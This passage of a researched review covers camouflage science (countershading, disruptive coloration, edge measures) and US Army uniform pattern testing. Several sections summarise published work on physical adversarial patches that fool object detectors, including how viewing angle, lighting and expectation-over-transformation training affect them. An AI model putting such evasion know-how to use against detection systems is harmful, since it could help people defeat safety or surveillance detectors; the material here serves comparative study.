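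When the pattern matched the light, people took two to four times as long to respond and found the target about half as often. A pattern for the wrong weather was almost as visible as plain colour.

The worked example predicts this result for the sun pattern under cloud, where the back and belly differ as much as on a plain body, but the belly is brighter. The example is less accurate for the cloud pattern in sun, which should have halved the shading. People found that target as often as the plain one, although their response times differed. This is probably because the sunlight in the experiment was much more directional than in the example. If the sun made a plain back ten times brighter than the belly, the cloud pattern would still leave it five times brighter.

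The direction of the remaining shading may also matter. Under cloud, people found the sun pattern slightly less often than plain colour. The sun pattern was then dark above and light below, like a hollow lit from above, while people were looking for a solid body. In sun, the cloud pattern was still light above, as a solid body would be.

The 2015 paper proposed two strategies for animals that live in changing light. An animal that needs to look as flat as possible across all conditions should have an intermediate pattern. In the worked example, a belly with 2.8 times the reflectance of the back would leave a brightness ratio of only 1.4 to 1 in either weather. An animal that mainly needs to avoid looking solid should have the strongest gradient it will ever need, even if this sometimes makes it look hollow. The 2018 results slightly support the second strategy, but the experiment did not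 include an intermediate pattern.

### Turning away from the best posture

In *Establishing the behavioural limits for countershaded camouflage*, Penacchio, Harris and Lovell (2017) used a similar search task to test the effect of posture. They kept the light fixed and turned the target by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 90 degrees. In separate experiments with seven to ten people each, they tilted its head up or down (pitch), rolled it around its long axis, or changed its compass direction (yaw).

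Turning the target 15 degrees about any axis made no detectable difference. At around 30 degrees, people generally found it faster and more often, although they were more easily fooled when it had only rolled. At 90 degrees, doubling the number of leaves hardly slowed the search, so the target stood out at a glance. Near the best posture, more leaves slowed the search, which suggests that people had to inspect the leaves one by one.

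Small groups may miss a small effect, so the result does not show that 15 degrees is harmless. A simple calculation, which is not a published result, suggests that the cost rises steadily. Suppose the light on a horizontal cylinder falls smoothly from 4 at the top to 1 at the bottom, following 2.5 + 1.5 cos θ, where θ is the angle from the top. A perfectly countershaded cylinder then rolls by an angle δ. At each point, the brightness relative to the background becomes

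(2.5 + 1.5 cos(θ + δ)) / (2.5 + 1.5 cos θ)

The brightest point is 1.5 times as bright as the darkest after a roll of 15 degrees, 2.2 times after 30 degrees and 3.1 times after 45 degrees. The shading increases gradually between 15 and 30 degrees, so the apparent limit probably depends on how much shading people can detect among the leaves.

The calculation also helps to explain why countershading beat plain colour in the posture study but barely did so in the wrong weather. Turning the body does not weaken the light, so a plain cylinder keeps its full brightness ratio of 4 to 1. A countershaded cylinder has a ratio of only 2.2 to 1 after a 30-degree roll. Cloud reduces the plain cylinder's ratio to 2 to 1, and the pattern made for sun has the same ratio in the opposite direction. The pattern has little advantage under cloud partly because the plain body is less conspicuous there.

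Penacchio and colleagues state that countershading worked better than plain colour in every posture, but they report one overall comparison for each axis, not the size of the advantage at each angle. After a 90-degree roll, the calculated ratio is 7.6 to 1, which is worse than on a plain cylinder, though an observer would see only part of the surface.

Posture matters most for an animal with matching left and right sides. When the sun is low, such an animal has to face towards or away from it for one pattern to suit both sides. In the 2015 simulation, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a deer turned only 15 degrees from the sun's direction matched the ground on one side and was visibly darker on the other. The search experiment found more tolerance for misalignment, but it used a different body and sun position. Under cloud or dense vegetation, which way the animal faces matters much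 less.

### Countershading tested on wild birds

Cuthill, Sanghera and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing countershading camouflage*, tested these predictions on birds in parks around Bristol. They printed patterns on paper, rolled each sheet into a small cylinder around a dead mealworm and pinned it to a bramble leaf. The patterns suited the sun's position at 3 p.m. on the day of the trial, and every cylinder pointed towards the sun. They started checking for missing mealworms an hour after setting out the last one, before the light had changed much.

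The table gives survival for five of the seven designs. The leaf-green cylinders were the colour of an average bramble leaf, as a bird would see it. The two-tone cylinders had a sharp boundary between dark and light.

| Pattern | Survived in direct sun | Survived in shade or under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sun pattern | 91% (49 of 54) | 78% (80 of 103) |
| Cloud pattern | 77% (37 of 48) | 92% (98 of 106) |
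| Plain leaf green | 63% (33 of 52) | 80% (82 of 103) |
| Two-tone | 67% (30 of 45) | 62% (68 of 109) |
| Plain, average shade of sun pattern | 41% (21 of 51) | 43% (46 of 106) |

Each countershaded pattern survived best in the light it was designed for. Out of direct sun, the sun pattern did no better than plain leaf green. People had similarly found patterns designed for the wrong light almost as easily as plain colour. But the benefit of countershading depends heavily on the plain colour used for comparison. A plain cylinder in the average shade of the sun pattern did far worse than a leaf-green one because it was too pale against the leaves.

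The two-tone result raises doubts about earlier evidence. Several experiments used pastry caterpillars with a dark half and a light half. Some of these took place in woodland or in winter, where a sharp boundary would not have cancelled the shading. Cuthill and colleagues suggest that the baits may have survived because they matched the background and had disruptive markings, or because handling smudged the boundary into a gradient.

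Penacchio and colleagues describe the difference between matched and mismatched patterns as much smaller with birds than in their 2018 search task. They note that the laboratory scenes isolated shading, while several other factors affect whether a bird takes a bait in a park. The size of the difference also depends on the measure used. Across both kinds of light, 92 per cent of matched cylinders and 77 per cent of mismatched ones survived, a gap of only 14 percentage points. But the final counts give a hazard ratio of about 0.33, meaning that birds took matched cylinders at about a third of the rate of mismatched ones. If people in the search task found targets at a constant rate, taking two to four times as long to find matched targets would correspond to hazard ratios between 0.5 and 0.25.

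On that scale the two effects are similar, but the comparison is rough. The bird figure is based on 47 baits taken, and the calculation does not account for differences between sites. In direct sun, the advantage of the sun pattern over the cloud pattern was only just statistically significant.

### Gravel, grass and mixed light

Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko (2026), in *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, let patterns evolve instead of calculating them. They photographed 28 British habitats in direct sun and again under a tent that diffused the light. Each photograph included a small grey button that showed how the light fell on a solid object, and a version of the CamoEvo software added patterns to the button. People then searched for these targets in an online game. After each round, the software replaced the 12 of the 24 targets that people had found fastest.

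Each habitat had three populations, one in direct light, one in diffuse light and one in a mixture of both. Over 20 generations and 1,764 plays, the median time to find a target rose from 0.65 to 1.03 seconds. Countershading strengthened fastest in direct light, about two thirds as fast in mixed light and about a fifth as fast in diffuse light. The mixed populations therefore moved towards a compromise without being programmed to.

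Stronger countershading helped targets survive on grass, other vegetation, bare ground and, to a lesser extent, leaf litter. It gave no benefit on gravel, where in some cases the opposite pattern evolved, with a lighter top. Hancock and colleagues suggest that a target among pebbles does not need to look flat, because the pebbles are solid and shaded too. Many of the evolved targets looked like single stones.

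Countershading also increased faster among vegetation and other uneven surfaces than on flat, open ground. This was unexpected because sunlight shades a body most on flat, open ground, so selection should have been strongest there if cancelling the shading were all that mattered. The formula gives the pattern that removes shading, but not how much removing it will help in a particular scene.

The game showed every target from above and always lined it up with the light in sunny scenes, so it did not test changes in viewpoint or posture. When Hancock and colleagues analysed how the patterns evolved, they left out populations that had become easier to find, so the results on countershading mainly describe populations in which camouflage improved.

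### Comparison with attacks under changed angle and light

A countershaded body in its ideal light resembles an adversarial input made for one view, because both closely fit one condition and become less effective when it changes. Published tests of printed patches provide a rough check on this comparison.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch that stops the detector YOLOv3 from recognising objects near it. The patch kept working when they tilted it up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when they rotated it more than 20 degrees in its own plane. A second patch, placed on the object it was meant to hide, was less consistent. Facing the camera, it cut a detector's confidence score for a tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13, but tilting it 30 degrees one way or the other around one axis raised the score to 0.60 or 0.77.

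Other tests found similar limits. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a patch worked best from straight ahead and acceptably from 30 degrees to either side, in 20 trials for each combination of angle and distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* found that patches generally became less effective as the angle increased, but the decline was erratic. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches failed in close views from a steep angle, but at 1 to 3 metres their success did not fall steadily with angle. It was 61 per cent below 15 degrees, 49 per cent between 15 and 45 degrees, and 67 per cent above 45 degrees.

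These ranges overlap with the 15 to 30 degrees in the countershading study, but the angles measure different things. A patch fails when it is viewed too obliquely or covers too few pixels in the image, whereas countershading fails when the body turns relative to the light. Moving the camera alone does not change the brightness of a matt surface.

Researchers had also trained many of these patches to tolerate rotation, as in expectation over transformation, and Yuan and Zhang found that such training widens the range of views in which a patch works. Countershading tolerates small turns without being designed to, because light changes gradually across a rounded body, while an attack fitted to one view can depend on much finer detail. A single-view attack may therefore be a poor analogy for countershading, even though each fits only one condition exactly.

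Schack and colleagues found that dimming the room hardly affected their adversarial patch, but overexposure made it useless. The patch also failed under some colours of light. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a printed patch became less effective as the light grew stronger. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), an attack that used a projector reduced a detector's confidence in a car by a median of 12.7 per cent at 100 lux and 8.9 per cent at 400 lux. The brighter room light probably weakened the attack by washing out the projected pattern.

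These three tests varied the strength or colour of the light, while the countershading experiments varied its direction. Dimming all the light equally would leave countershading intact, because the ratio of brightness between back and belly would stay the same. A flat patch has no back and belly that could receive different amounts of light. Adversarial textures on curved car bodies would be a closer comparison, especially if researchers changed the direction of the light but kept its overall strength constant.

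An attacker optimises an adversarial patch against a particular model, whereas countershading can be calculated from just the light, the body's shape and the background. Countershading should therefore work, without a surrogate model, against any observer that relies on shading, but it offers little protection from one that uses outline or movement.

In the linear model of expectation over transformation, an attacker can often make up for conflicting views with a larger perturbation budget. A stronger pattern doesn't help a countershaded animal in the same way, because each kind of light has one ideal gradient and a stronger one makes the belly too bright. No single pattern can fully cancel lighting ratios of both 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, however much pigment the animal has, but the animal can sometimes avoid the problem by turning towards the sun or moving into shade.

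## Disruptive coloration and the detection of edges

Countershading can make a rounded body look flat, but the outline is often still enough to reveal the animal. Disruptive coloration hides the outline. Some patches at the edge of the body blend into the background and others stand out, so the strongest edges in the scene no longer follow the animal's shape.

### From edges to outlines

Vision begins with local comparisons of brightness. A simple computer version, the Sobel filter, takes a three-by-three block of pixels and subtracts the brightness of the bottom row from that of the top row, counting the middle pixel of each row twice. The result is near zero on an even surface and large where a light region meets a dark one along a horizontal line. The same filter turned 90 degrees responds to vertical edges. A Gabor filter works similarly but uses a few soft-edged stripes, and wider stripes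 pick up coarser edges. Many nerve cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges in much the same way.

An edge-detecting filter responds to the edge of a spot on a wing just as it does to the edge of the wing. In *Disruptive coloration, crypsis and edge detection in early visual processing*, Stevens and Cuthill (2006) ran an edge-detection model on photographs of their artificial moths, after adjusting the photographs to match birds' colour vision. On moths with disruptive patterns, the model found false edges inside the body instead of the true edge around it.

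According to McLellan and colleagues, Daniel Osorio and Mandyam Srinivasan had found that edge detectors responded indistinguishably to the spotted marsh frog's markings and its body outline. The frog's patches have enhanced edges. Egan and colleagues (2016) report that the light patches become whiter at their borders and the dark patches blacker, so contrast is highest where the two meet.

After detecting edges, an observer has to work out which ones belong together. People tend to group neighbouring regions that look alike. If a dark patch on a moth's wing looks more like the dark bark beside it than like the pale patch next to it on the wing, an observer may group the dark patch with the bark. Cott called this differential blending.

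Espinosa and Cuthill (2014), in *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping*, tested whether grouping matters in addition to edge detection. Volunteers viewed two-tone squares that seemed to lie on a background of two-tone stripes. They looked for a small circle, 10 per cent lighter than whatever was directly behind it, and pressed a key to show which half of the screen it was on. Some circles had a single tone and lay on a plain area. Others had two tones and lay across a boundary between two stripes, down the middle of a square, or between a square and the stripe behind it. All three kinds of boundary had the same two tones, so an edge filter would respond to them equally, but only the last kind separated what looked like two different objects.

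Each colour scheme had 25 volunteers. In grey displays, people made the most errors when the circle lay across two objects. The result was the same in red and green, but in yellow and blue it appeared only with large squares. Search times were less consistent. In grey displays with large squares, people took longest to find circles on the boundary between stripes. Edge detection alone can't explain the errors, so a disruptive pattern probably also interferes with how observers group edges into objects.

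### A measure of false edges

In 2017, biologists had several ways to calculate from a photograph how well an animal was camouflaged, but they had rarely checked these measures against real searches. *Quantifying camouflage* (Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens, 2017) compared many of them and added a new one, the Gabor edge disruption ratio (GabRat).

The software first works out the direction of the animal's outline at each point. It then applies two Gabor filters to the picture at that point. One responds to edges that run along the outline, which reveal the animal's shape, and its output is *E*ₚ. The other responds to edges that cross the outline at right angles, which are the false ones, and its output is *E*ₒ. GabRat is the average, over all *n* points on the outline, of the false edge's share of the total:

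GabRat = (1/*n*) Σ |*E*ₒ| / (|*E*ₒ| + |*E*ₚ|)

A value near 0 means that the true outline dominates. Above 0.5, the false edges are stronger.

A simple calculation, which is not a published result, shows how the ratio depends on the background. Suppose the outline runs horizontally through the middle of a small square window. The lower half is inside the animal, where a dark patch of brightness *d* sits beside a light patch of brightness *l*. The upper half is an even background of brightness *b*. Comparing the lower half with the upper half gives a true edge of |*d* + *l* − 2*b*|. Comparing left with right gives a false edge of |*l* − *d*|, because the even background cancels out.

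| Brightness of patches | Background | False edge | True edge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same pattern, but the darker background in the second row halves the ratio. In the third row, more contrast between the patches makes up for part of the loss. In the last row, one patch matches the background exactly and the other is much too bright. The false edge is stronger than in the first row, but the ratio is lower because the bright patch also strengthens the true outline. Dimming the whole scene would not change these ratios, since both edges would weaken by the same factor.

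Troscianko and colleagues tested the measures with people who searched photographs of tree bark for triangular, two-tone "prey" and touched the screen when they found one. Software generated each target from its own background. Some targets had patches that ran up to the outline, while others had a similar pattern that faded out before reaching it. The table shows how much variation in capture times some of the measures explained.

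| Measure | What it compares | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| GabRat | False and true edges at the outline | 8.34% |
| SIFT, nearby background | Distinctive features that target and background share | 5.65% |
| Type of target | Patches that reach the outline or stop short of it | 3.71% |
| DisRat | Number of edges near the outline and elsewhere, whatever their direction | Under 0.01% |
| Average brightness | Target and whole background | 0.04% |

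These percentages look low because much depends on where a person happens to look. The target's position on the screen explained 8.75 per cent. People took an average of 4.4 seconds to catch the tenth of targets with the highest GabRat values and 2.0 seconds to catch the tenth with the lowest. GabRat used only about 0.26 per cent of the pixels in each scene.

DisRat rose to 0.56 per cent when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship, but it was still far behind. It counts edges near the outline regardless of direction, so it cannot distinguish an edge that hides the outline from one that reveals it. Brightness could have little effect because the researchers gave all the backgrounds a similar average brightness and matched the targets to them. The ranking may change in scenes where prey can be much too light or too dark.

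The original measure also produces errors because its software rounds the direction of the outline to one of four angles. Tanahashi, Lin and Lin (2025), in *An overview of GabRat edge disruption and its new extensions*, applied it to a plain white circle on a black background, which has no false edges, and got an average of 0.085. Rotating one picture of an insect by 22.5 degrees changed its score from 0.030 to 0.173. In the 2017 experiment, two example targets from near the top and bottom of the range scored 0.40 and 0.20, so errors of this size could seriously distort a comparison between animals of different shapes. They probably had less effect on that experiment, because all its targets were triangles of the same size.

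Tanahashi and colleagues correct the error by repeating the calculation, typically 1,000 times, with the filters starting at random angles. Another version also puts the animal at random positions and angles on the background and averages the scores. Expectation over transformation also averages over random placements, but it uses the average to improve the pattern, whereas this software only measures an existing one.

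### Whether disruption needs a matching background

Disruptive coloration would be the most robust kind of camouflage described so far if it worked equally well on every background. Field experiments with artificial moths have tested how close it comes to doing so.

*Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* tested the predictions that markings protect a moth better at the edge of its wings than elsewhere, and that strong contrast between the colours increases this effect. Birds' attacks supported both predictions. Because the colours came from the background, the experiment did not show what happens when the patches do not match the background.

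In *Disruptive coloration provides camouflage independent of background matching*, Schaefer and Stobbe (2006) gave some moths colours unlike the background. When these moths had disruptive patterns at the edge of their wings, they survived better in varied habitats than moths with the same patterns further in, and better than moths that resembled the background. The protection from interior markings depended on the background. They concluded that disruptive patterns at the outline work independently of background matching.

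Martin Stevens and colleagues made artificial moths, some with patches that did not match the average lightness of the trees. Disruptive patterns protected the moths less when some patches did not match, but these moths still survived better than moths with equivalent non-disruptive patterns.

In both studies, a disruptive pattern still helped when its colours were wrong for the background. The studies differ on whether a mismatch reduces the protection. Schaefer and Stobbe's moths show that disruption can outweigh a poor match, but a moth could benefit from disruption and still do better with matching colours. Stevens and colleagues tested more directly whether disruption works independently of colour matching. They compared disruptive moths with and without a match, and the match made a difference. The calculation above gives the same result, because a patch that is too bright strengthens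 the true outline along with the false edge.

Later work mostly supports the idea that disruption works partly independently of background matching. In *Disruptive camouflage impairs object recognition* (2013), people searching for computer-generated moths were less likely to detect those with more patches crossing the outline, even when the extra patches worsened the match to the background. In an experiment described in Nautilus, disruptive moths were the hardest for people to find, but they became easier to find once their contrast exceeded that of the background. People also learned to find high-contrast disruptive moths faster than low-contrast ones. Espinosa and Cuthill conclude from earlier experiments that Cott was wrong to recommend mixing matching colours with very conspicuous ones, because the conspicuous colours attract attention. Military designers have also traditionally matched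 the blotches in a pattern to those in the background, according to *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns*.

The measured disruptiveness of real patterns also changes with the background. *Snake markings facilitate diverse anti-predator functions depending on habitat and viewing angle* used GabRat to compare zigzags, spots, stripes and plain colour on model snakes, as foxes and kites would see them. Zigzags had the highest GabRat values overall. On brown snakes, zigzags and spots were significantly more disruptive than plain colour only against heathland and meadow. On grey snakes, they were more disruptive against every background except sand.

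Disruption may be most useful to animals that match their surroundings badly. *Crypsis by background matching and disruptive coloration as drivers of substrate occupation*, a study of praying mantises on Amazonian tree trunks, suggests that edge disruption can help green mantises where they match the background poorly. It cites a similar pattern in young shore crabs. Neither comparison shows that the disruption evolved to make up for the mismatch.

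### Corners, edges and broken surfaces

If disruption works by hiding the outline, some parts of the outline may matter more than others. Research on human vision since the 1950s has found that people recognise shapes mainly by their corners, where the outline changes direction most sharply. McLellan and colleagues therefore expected moths with disrupted corners to survive better than moths with disrupted sides.

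The first experiment used 1,080 solid triangular targets, 3D-printed and all painted one colour to match eucalyptus bark as a bird would see it. Some had corners that were 4 millimetres lower or higher than the rest of the surface, others had sides that were lower or higher, and two plain designs were flat. The second experiment used 900 flat paper targets bearing photographs of the same shapes.

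Neither experiment found any effect of the disruption's location. Disrupted targets did not even survive better than flat ones. This conflicts with *Camouflage using three-dimensional surface disruption* (King, Hemmi and Kelley, 2023), which found that wild birds took fewer solid moths with broken surfaces than with continuous ones. McLellan and colleagues suggest that their targets already matched the bark so well that disruption could add little.

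The experiment is a weak test of disruptive coloration in Cott's sense, because the targets had no contrasting colours. The only false edges were shadows at the steps, and the researchers oriented the targets at random to the sun. Unlike painted edges, these shadows would have changed through the day and disappeared under cloud. The result is therefore better evidence about relief than about colour, and whether birds rely on corners remains open.

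### Locating a target and identifying it

Most search experiments cannot separate locating a target from identifying it, because people press a key only after doing both. The 2013 experiment came closer by tracking eye movements. When moths had more patches across their outline, people looked at them for longer before attacking, and more often looked at them, failed to recognise them and moved on.

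Sharman, Moncrieff and Lovell (2018), in *Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification*, measured the two separately. They briefly showed people a leafy scene containing the silhouette of one of eight animals, such as a wolf, a rabbit or a crocodile, and asked which quarter of the scene it was in and whether it was a predator or prey. The software shortened the display after three correct answers and lengthened it after a mistake, until it settled on how long a person needed to see the scene to answer correctly 79 per cent of the time.

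The animals were plain, disruptive, or disruptive with enhanced edges like the marsh frog's. Each appeared both on a matching background and on one that the researchers had darkened to half its brightness, which made the animal stand out. The results from 25 people depended on the background.

| Background | Time needed to locate the animal | Time needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Longer only with enhanced edges (over 0.2 s, against about 0.07 s for plain) | Longer with disruption, and longer still with enhanced edges |
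| Darkened | About the same for all three | Longer only with enhanced edges |

On the darkened background, people located every kind of animal equally quickly, so the pattern no longer hid where the animal was. Sharman and colleagues report that enhanced edges still increased identification time by 37 per cent, or around 0.2 seconds, compared with plain colour. The Bayes factor for this delay was 13, meaning that the data were 13 times as probable if the delay was real as if it was not. People move their eyes about three times a second, so such a delay could matter to a predator or its prey.

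Ordinary disruptive patterns had less effect than expected and did not detectably increase the time taken to locate targets, even on the matching background. Enhanced edges may work differently, for instance by making parts of the body seem to lie at different depths, or they may just be stronger false edges. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations because the enhanced patterns also had more contrast and the researchers did not test enhanced edges without disruption.

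### Edges, textures and shapes in neural networks

Image-recognition networks also begin with small filters, which they learn from data. Training on ordinary photographs usually produces a first layer of Gabor-like edge filters and colour patches. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested how general a network's layers are by copying them into another network that had to recognise different objects. The first two layers worked almost as well in the new network as in the old one, but copying later layers without retraining them lowered accuracy. Early filters are therefore largely shared between networks with different tasks.

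Networks with the same early filters can still rely on different features to identify an object. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly named the shape. The standard network ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). For several years, researchers took this to mean that networks identify objects by texture and people by shape.

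That conclusion now looks too simple. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the 2018 pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more space than the shape. The textures also contained pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have prompted them to think about shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background raises a network's score for relying on shape, even though the shape has not changed.

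People also struggled to recognise the textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people identified the shapes in the older pictures 73 per cent of the time but the textures only 29 per cent. With new pictures designed to be clearer, the figures were 98 and 80 per cent. Part of the original difference between people and networks may therefore have arisen because people could not name some of the textures.

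Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture while keeping the main edges, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly destroys the overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on the same pictures.

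An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without overall shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. In that last test, people kept 76 per cent, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 per cent, and the newer network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent. The older networks depended mostly on small pieces of contour, and better training removed much of that dependence. Models trained on both pictures and text were the closest to people.

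Other recent work still finds a gap. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks favour texture and that language guidance during training moves them towards shape, though the study used conflicting pictures like those of 2018. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), researchers trained networks on images that imitate how human sight develops from infancy. One version favoured shape 83 per cent of the time, more than any other current model in the comparison and close to the 88 per cent for children aged four to six.

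The results of Burgert and colleagues are the most informative for camouflage. False edges should easily confuse a network that depends on short pieces of contour, perhaps more easily than they confuse a person. Shuffling creates false edges along the grid but also moves the parts of the object, so it does not isolate the effect of the edges. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for remote sensing rely more on texture than ordinary vision models do, so a pattern that breaks up an outline might be less effective against a detector of vehicles in satellite images than against one at street level.

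### Disruptive patterns on machine detectors

Few studies have tested neural networks on animals with disruptive coloration, and these studies lack good controls. *Boundary-Guided Camouflaged Object Detection* (2022) reported that networks built to find camouflaged animals often drew coarse or incomplete outlines when the animal's edges were disrupted. Its solution was to train the network on object edges as well as whole objects.

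*SeamCam* (Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) uses general-purpose networks to score how well an animal is hidden. One network takes the photograph and the animal's name and proposes up to seven boxes. Another outlines whatever is in each box. The software then tries every combination of these outlines, up to 127, and keeps the one that overlaps best with the animal's real shape. The score is 1 minus that overlap, so an animal that the networks miss completely scores 1.

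Three photographs of animals with disruptive patterns scored 0.63, 0.85 and 1.0. Monsefi and colleagues say the patterns cause the networks to miss the animal or to outline parts of the background that look like it. This is plausible, but they did not test the same animals with the markings removed or moved inwards, as field biologists did with moths. The animals may have scored highly because they also matched the background.

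The method agrees fairly well with people. When 94 people judged which of two animals was better camouflaged, it agreed with the majority on 78.8 per cent of pairs. Replacing its networks with three other combinations gave between 77.5 and 79.7 per cent. Despite these similar totals, the combinations may have made mistakes on different pairs. Two methods that each agree with people on 79 per cent of pairs could agree with each other on as few as 58 per cent, if they never made a mistake on the same pair.

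Monsefi and colleagues also used the score to help train an image generator that paints new backgrounds around animals. A network that had no part in the training then outlined the animals less accurately. Its outlines overlapped with them by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.64 and 0.75 for backgrounds from two earlier generators. Some of that improvement may come from starting with a different generator. The experiment left the animals' patterns unchanged, so it is stronger evidence that background matching transfers between networks than that disruption does.

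### Early features and late ones

These findings suggest a hypothesis about adversarial inputs. If most observers start with similar edge filters but use the results differently, an attack on those filters should work across more observers or viewing conditions than an attack on a late feature peculiar to one network. The evidence is better for observers than for viewing conditions.

Patterns that cross the outline have protected targets from wild birds and people, and have misled a simple edge-detection model with no information about any particular predator. GabRat predicted human searches using filters that were not fitted to the searchers. Yosinski's experiments with copied layers show that networks share their early stages too. These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but they do not compare attacks on early layers with attacks on late ones. Networks trained on similar photographs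 may also share many late features.

For viewing conditions, there is more evidence against the hypothesis. An early filter covers a small area, so its response at the outline depends on what is next to the animal. The snakes' zigzags were more disruptive on some backgrounds than on others. Distance also matters. GabRat predicted capture times best with filters of one particular width, and Troscianko and colleagues note that a pattern can be disruptive at one distance while its outline is easy to see at another. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the attack on stop signs that worked better from further away had the coarser pattern. Coarseness may matter more than the stage of processing that an attack disturbs.

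Camouflage's effect on recognition, which comes late in perception, can also survive a change that removes its earlier effect on detection. When Sharman and colleagues darkened the background, enhanced edges no longer hid the animal's location but still delayed its identification. Schaefer and Stobbe, who made the strongest claim that disruption is independent of the background, attributed this independence to how predators recognise prey rather than how they detect signals.

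A pattern may disturb one stage of an observer's visual processing and cause a failure at another. False edges enter at the first filters, and recognition may fail later because it receives the wrong edges. Separating the two stages is difficult in a bird, but an attacker with full access to a surrogate model can choose which layer to disturb. Qian Huang and colleagues did this in 2019 and found that adversarial images transferred better to other networks when the attack targeted a middle layer rather than an early or late one. They tested digital images on different models, not printed patterns seen from different views.

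A fair test would compare attacks on early, middle and late layers with the same perturbation budget and success rate on the surrogate model. Researchers would then vary the background, distance and lighting separately from the target model. If the early-layer attack still worked on new models but failed at new distances, the hypothesis would hold for changes of model but not for changes in viewing conditions.

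## Military patterns tested on people and on machine detectors

In 2005 the US Army began issuing a uniform in a single pattern for woodland, desert and city, the Universal Camouflage Pattern (UCP). It had adopted the pattern without testing it. Five years later it started replacing the uniform in Afghanistan, where soldiers complained that it did not hide them. The Army's own tests found several patterns that did better than the UCP in all three kinds of terrain, so the UCP's failure does not rule out compromise camouflage in general.

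### Adoption before testing

*Warfighter Support* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compares how the US services chose their new uniforms. Until 2002 they all wore the Army's woodland and desert patterns. The Marine Corps then introduced MARPAT, a digital pattern (one built from small square blocks) with separate woodland and desert colours. The Corps had started with about 70 candidates. In field tests of the last two, observers gave MARPAT an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale and Tiger Stripe 4.16. Development cost $319,000 in total.

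The Army wanted one uniform that would perform acceptably in woodland, desert and urban terrain. In 2002 its research centre at Natick, Massachusetts (NSRDEC), began field-testing 13 combinations of pattern and colour. The office in charge of soldiers' equipment chose the Universal Camouflage Pattern (UCP) before those tests ended. The UCP was not one of the 13, and nobody had tested it when the Army's Chief of Staff approved it in June 2004. A briefing to him three months earlier had covered the number of uniforms per soldier, their cost and the timetable, but no test results. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later asked about the choice, the equipment office could not produce a performance report or explain how the pattern had originated.

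The trials of 2002 to 2004 therefore provide no evidence about the UCP. Natick finished its evaluation later in 2005, when soldiers were already wearing the UCP, and recommended a different pattern, Desert Brush, as the best for all terrains.

In 2009 a congressional committee told the Defense Department to give troops in Afghanistan a suitable pattern. The Army sent a team to photograph the terrain, ran new tests and in 2010 began issuing MultiCam, a commercial pattern also meant for several terrains. The Army put the extra cost for 2010 and 2011 at more than $38.8 million. Officials estimated that replacing the whole Army's uniforms and protective gear could cost up to $4 billion over five years.

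### How the image-based test worked

NSRDEC's *Photosimulation Camouflage Detection Test* (2009) compared 18 patterns, including the UCP and MultiCam. Photographs let every observer see the same scenes in the same light, which is impossible in a field trial that lasts several days.

The team chose three scenes at each of three US sites, one woodland, one desert and one urban. At each scene, people wearing the different uniforms stood in quick succession on a marked spot with their backs to the camera. The photographer then moved closer and repeated the series, starting at 400 metres and ending at 25 metres, or at 125 metres in the urban scenes.

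Observers sat far enough from the screen for the target to look as large as it would in the field. Each observer judged one pattern in all nine scenes, starting with the most distant picture, and had up to 14 seconds to click on the person before the next picture appeared. The final analysis included 13 of the patterns and 885 observers, nearly all of them serving soldiers.

The main result for each pattern is the distance at which half the observers had found the target. In about a fifth of the series, an observer clicked on the target in a distant picture and then missed it in a closer one, so the distant click may have been a lucky guess. NSRDEC therefore looked for the most distant group of four consecutive pictures with at least three hits, and used the furthest hit in that group as the detection distance.

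The table shows how much shorter the median detection distance was than for the UCP.

| Pattern | Desert | Urban | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCam | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| Desert Brush | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Desert MARPAT | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Best in that terrain | 37% (British desert) | 24% (Desert MARPAT) | 77% (Chinese woodland) |

If observers found the UCP at 100 metres in woodland, for example, they would find MultiCam at 64 metres. A fourth pattern, from Syria, also beat the UCP in every terrain. The four patterns improved on the UCP by 10 to 36 per cent across the three terrains, and by at least 16 per cent in desert and woodland. The 10 per cent must be the Syrian pattern's result in the urban scenes, since the other three did better there.

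### A poor compromise and a better one

The UCP hid people less well than another pattern did in all three terrains, so it could not be the best compromise, however common each terrain was. In woodland, even the two desert patterns hid people better than the UCP.

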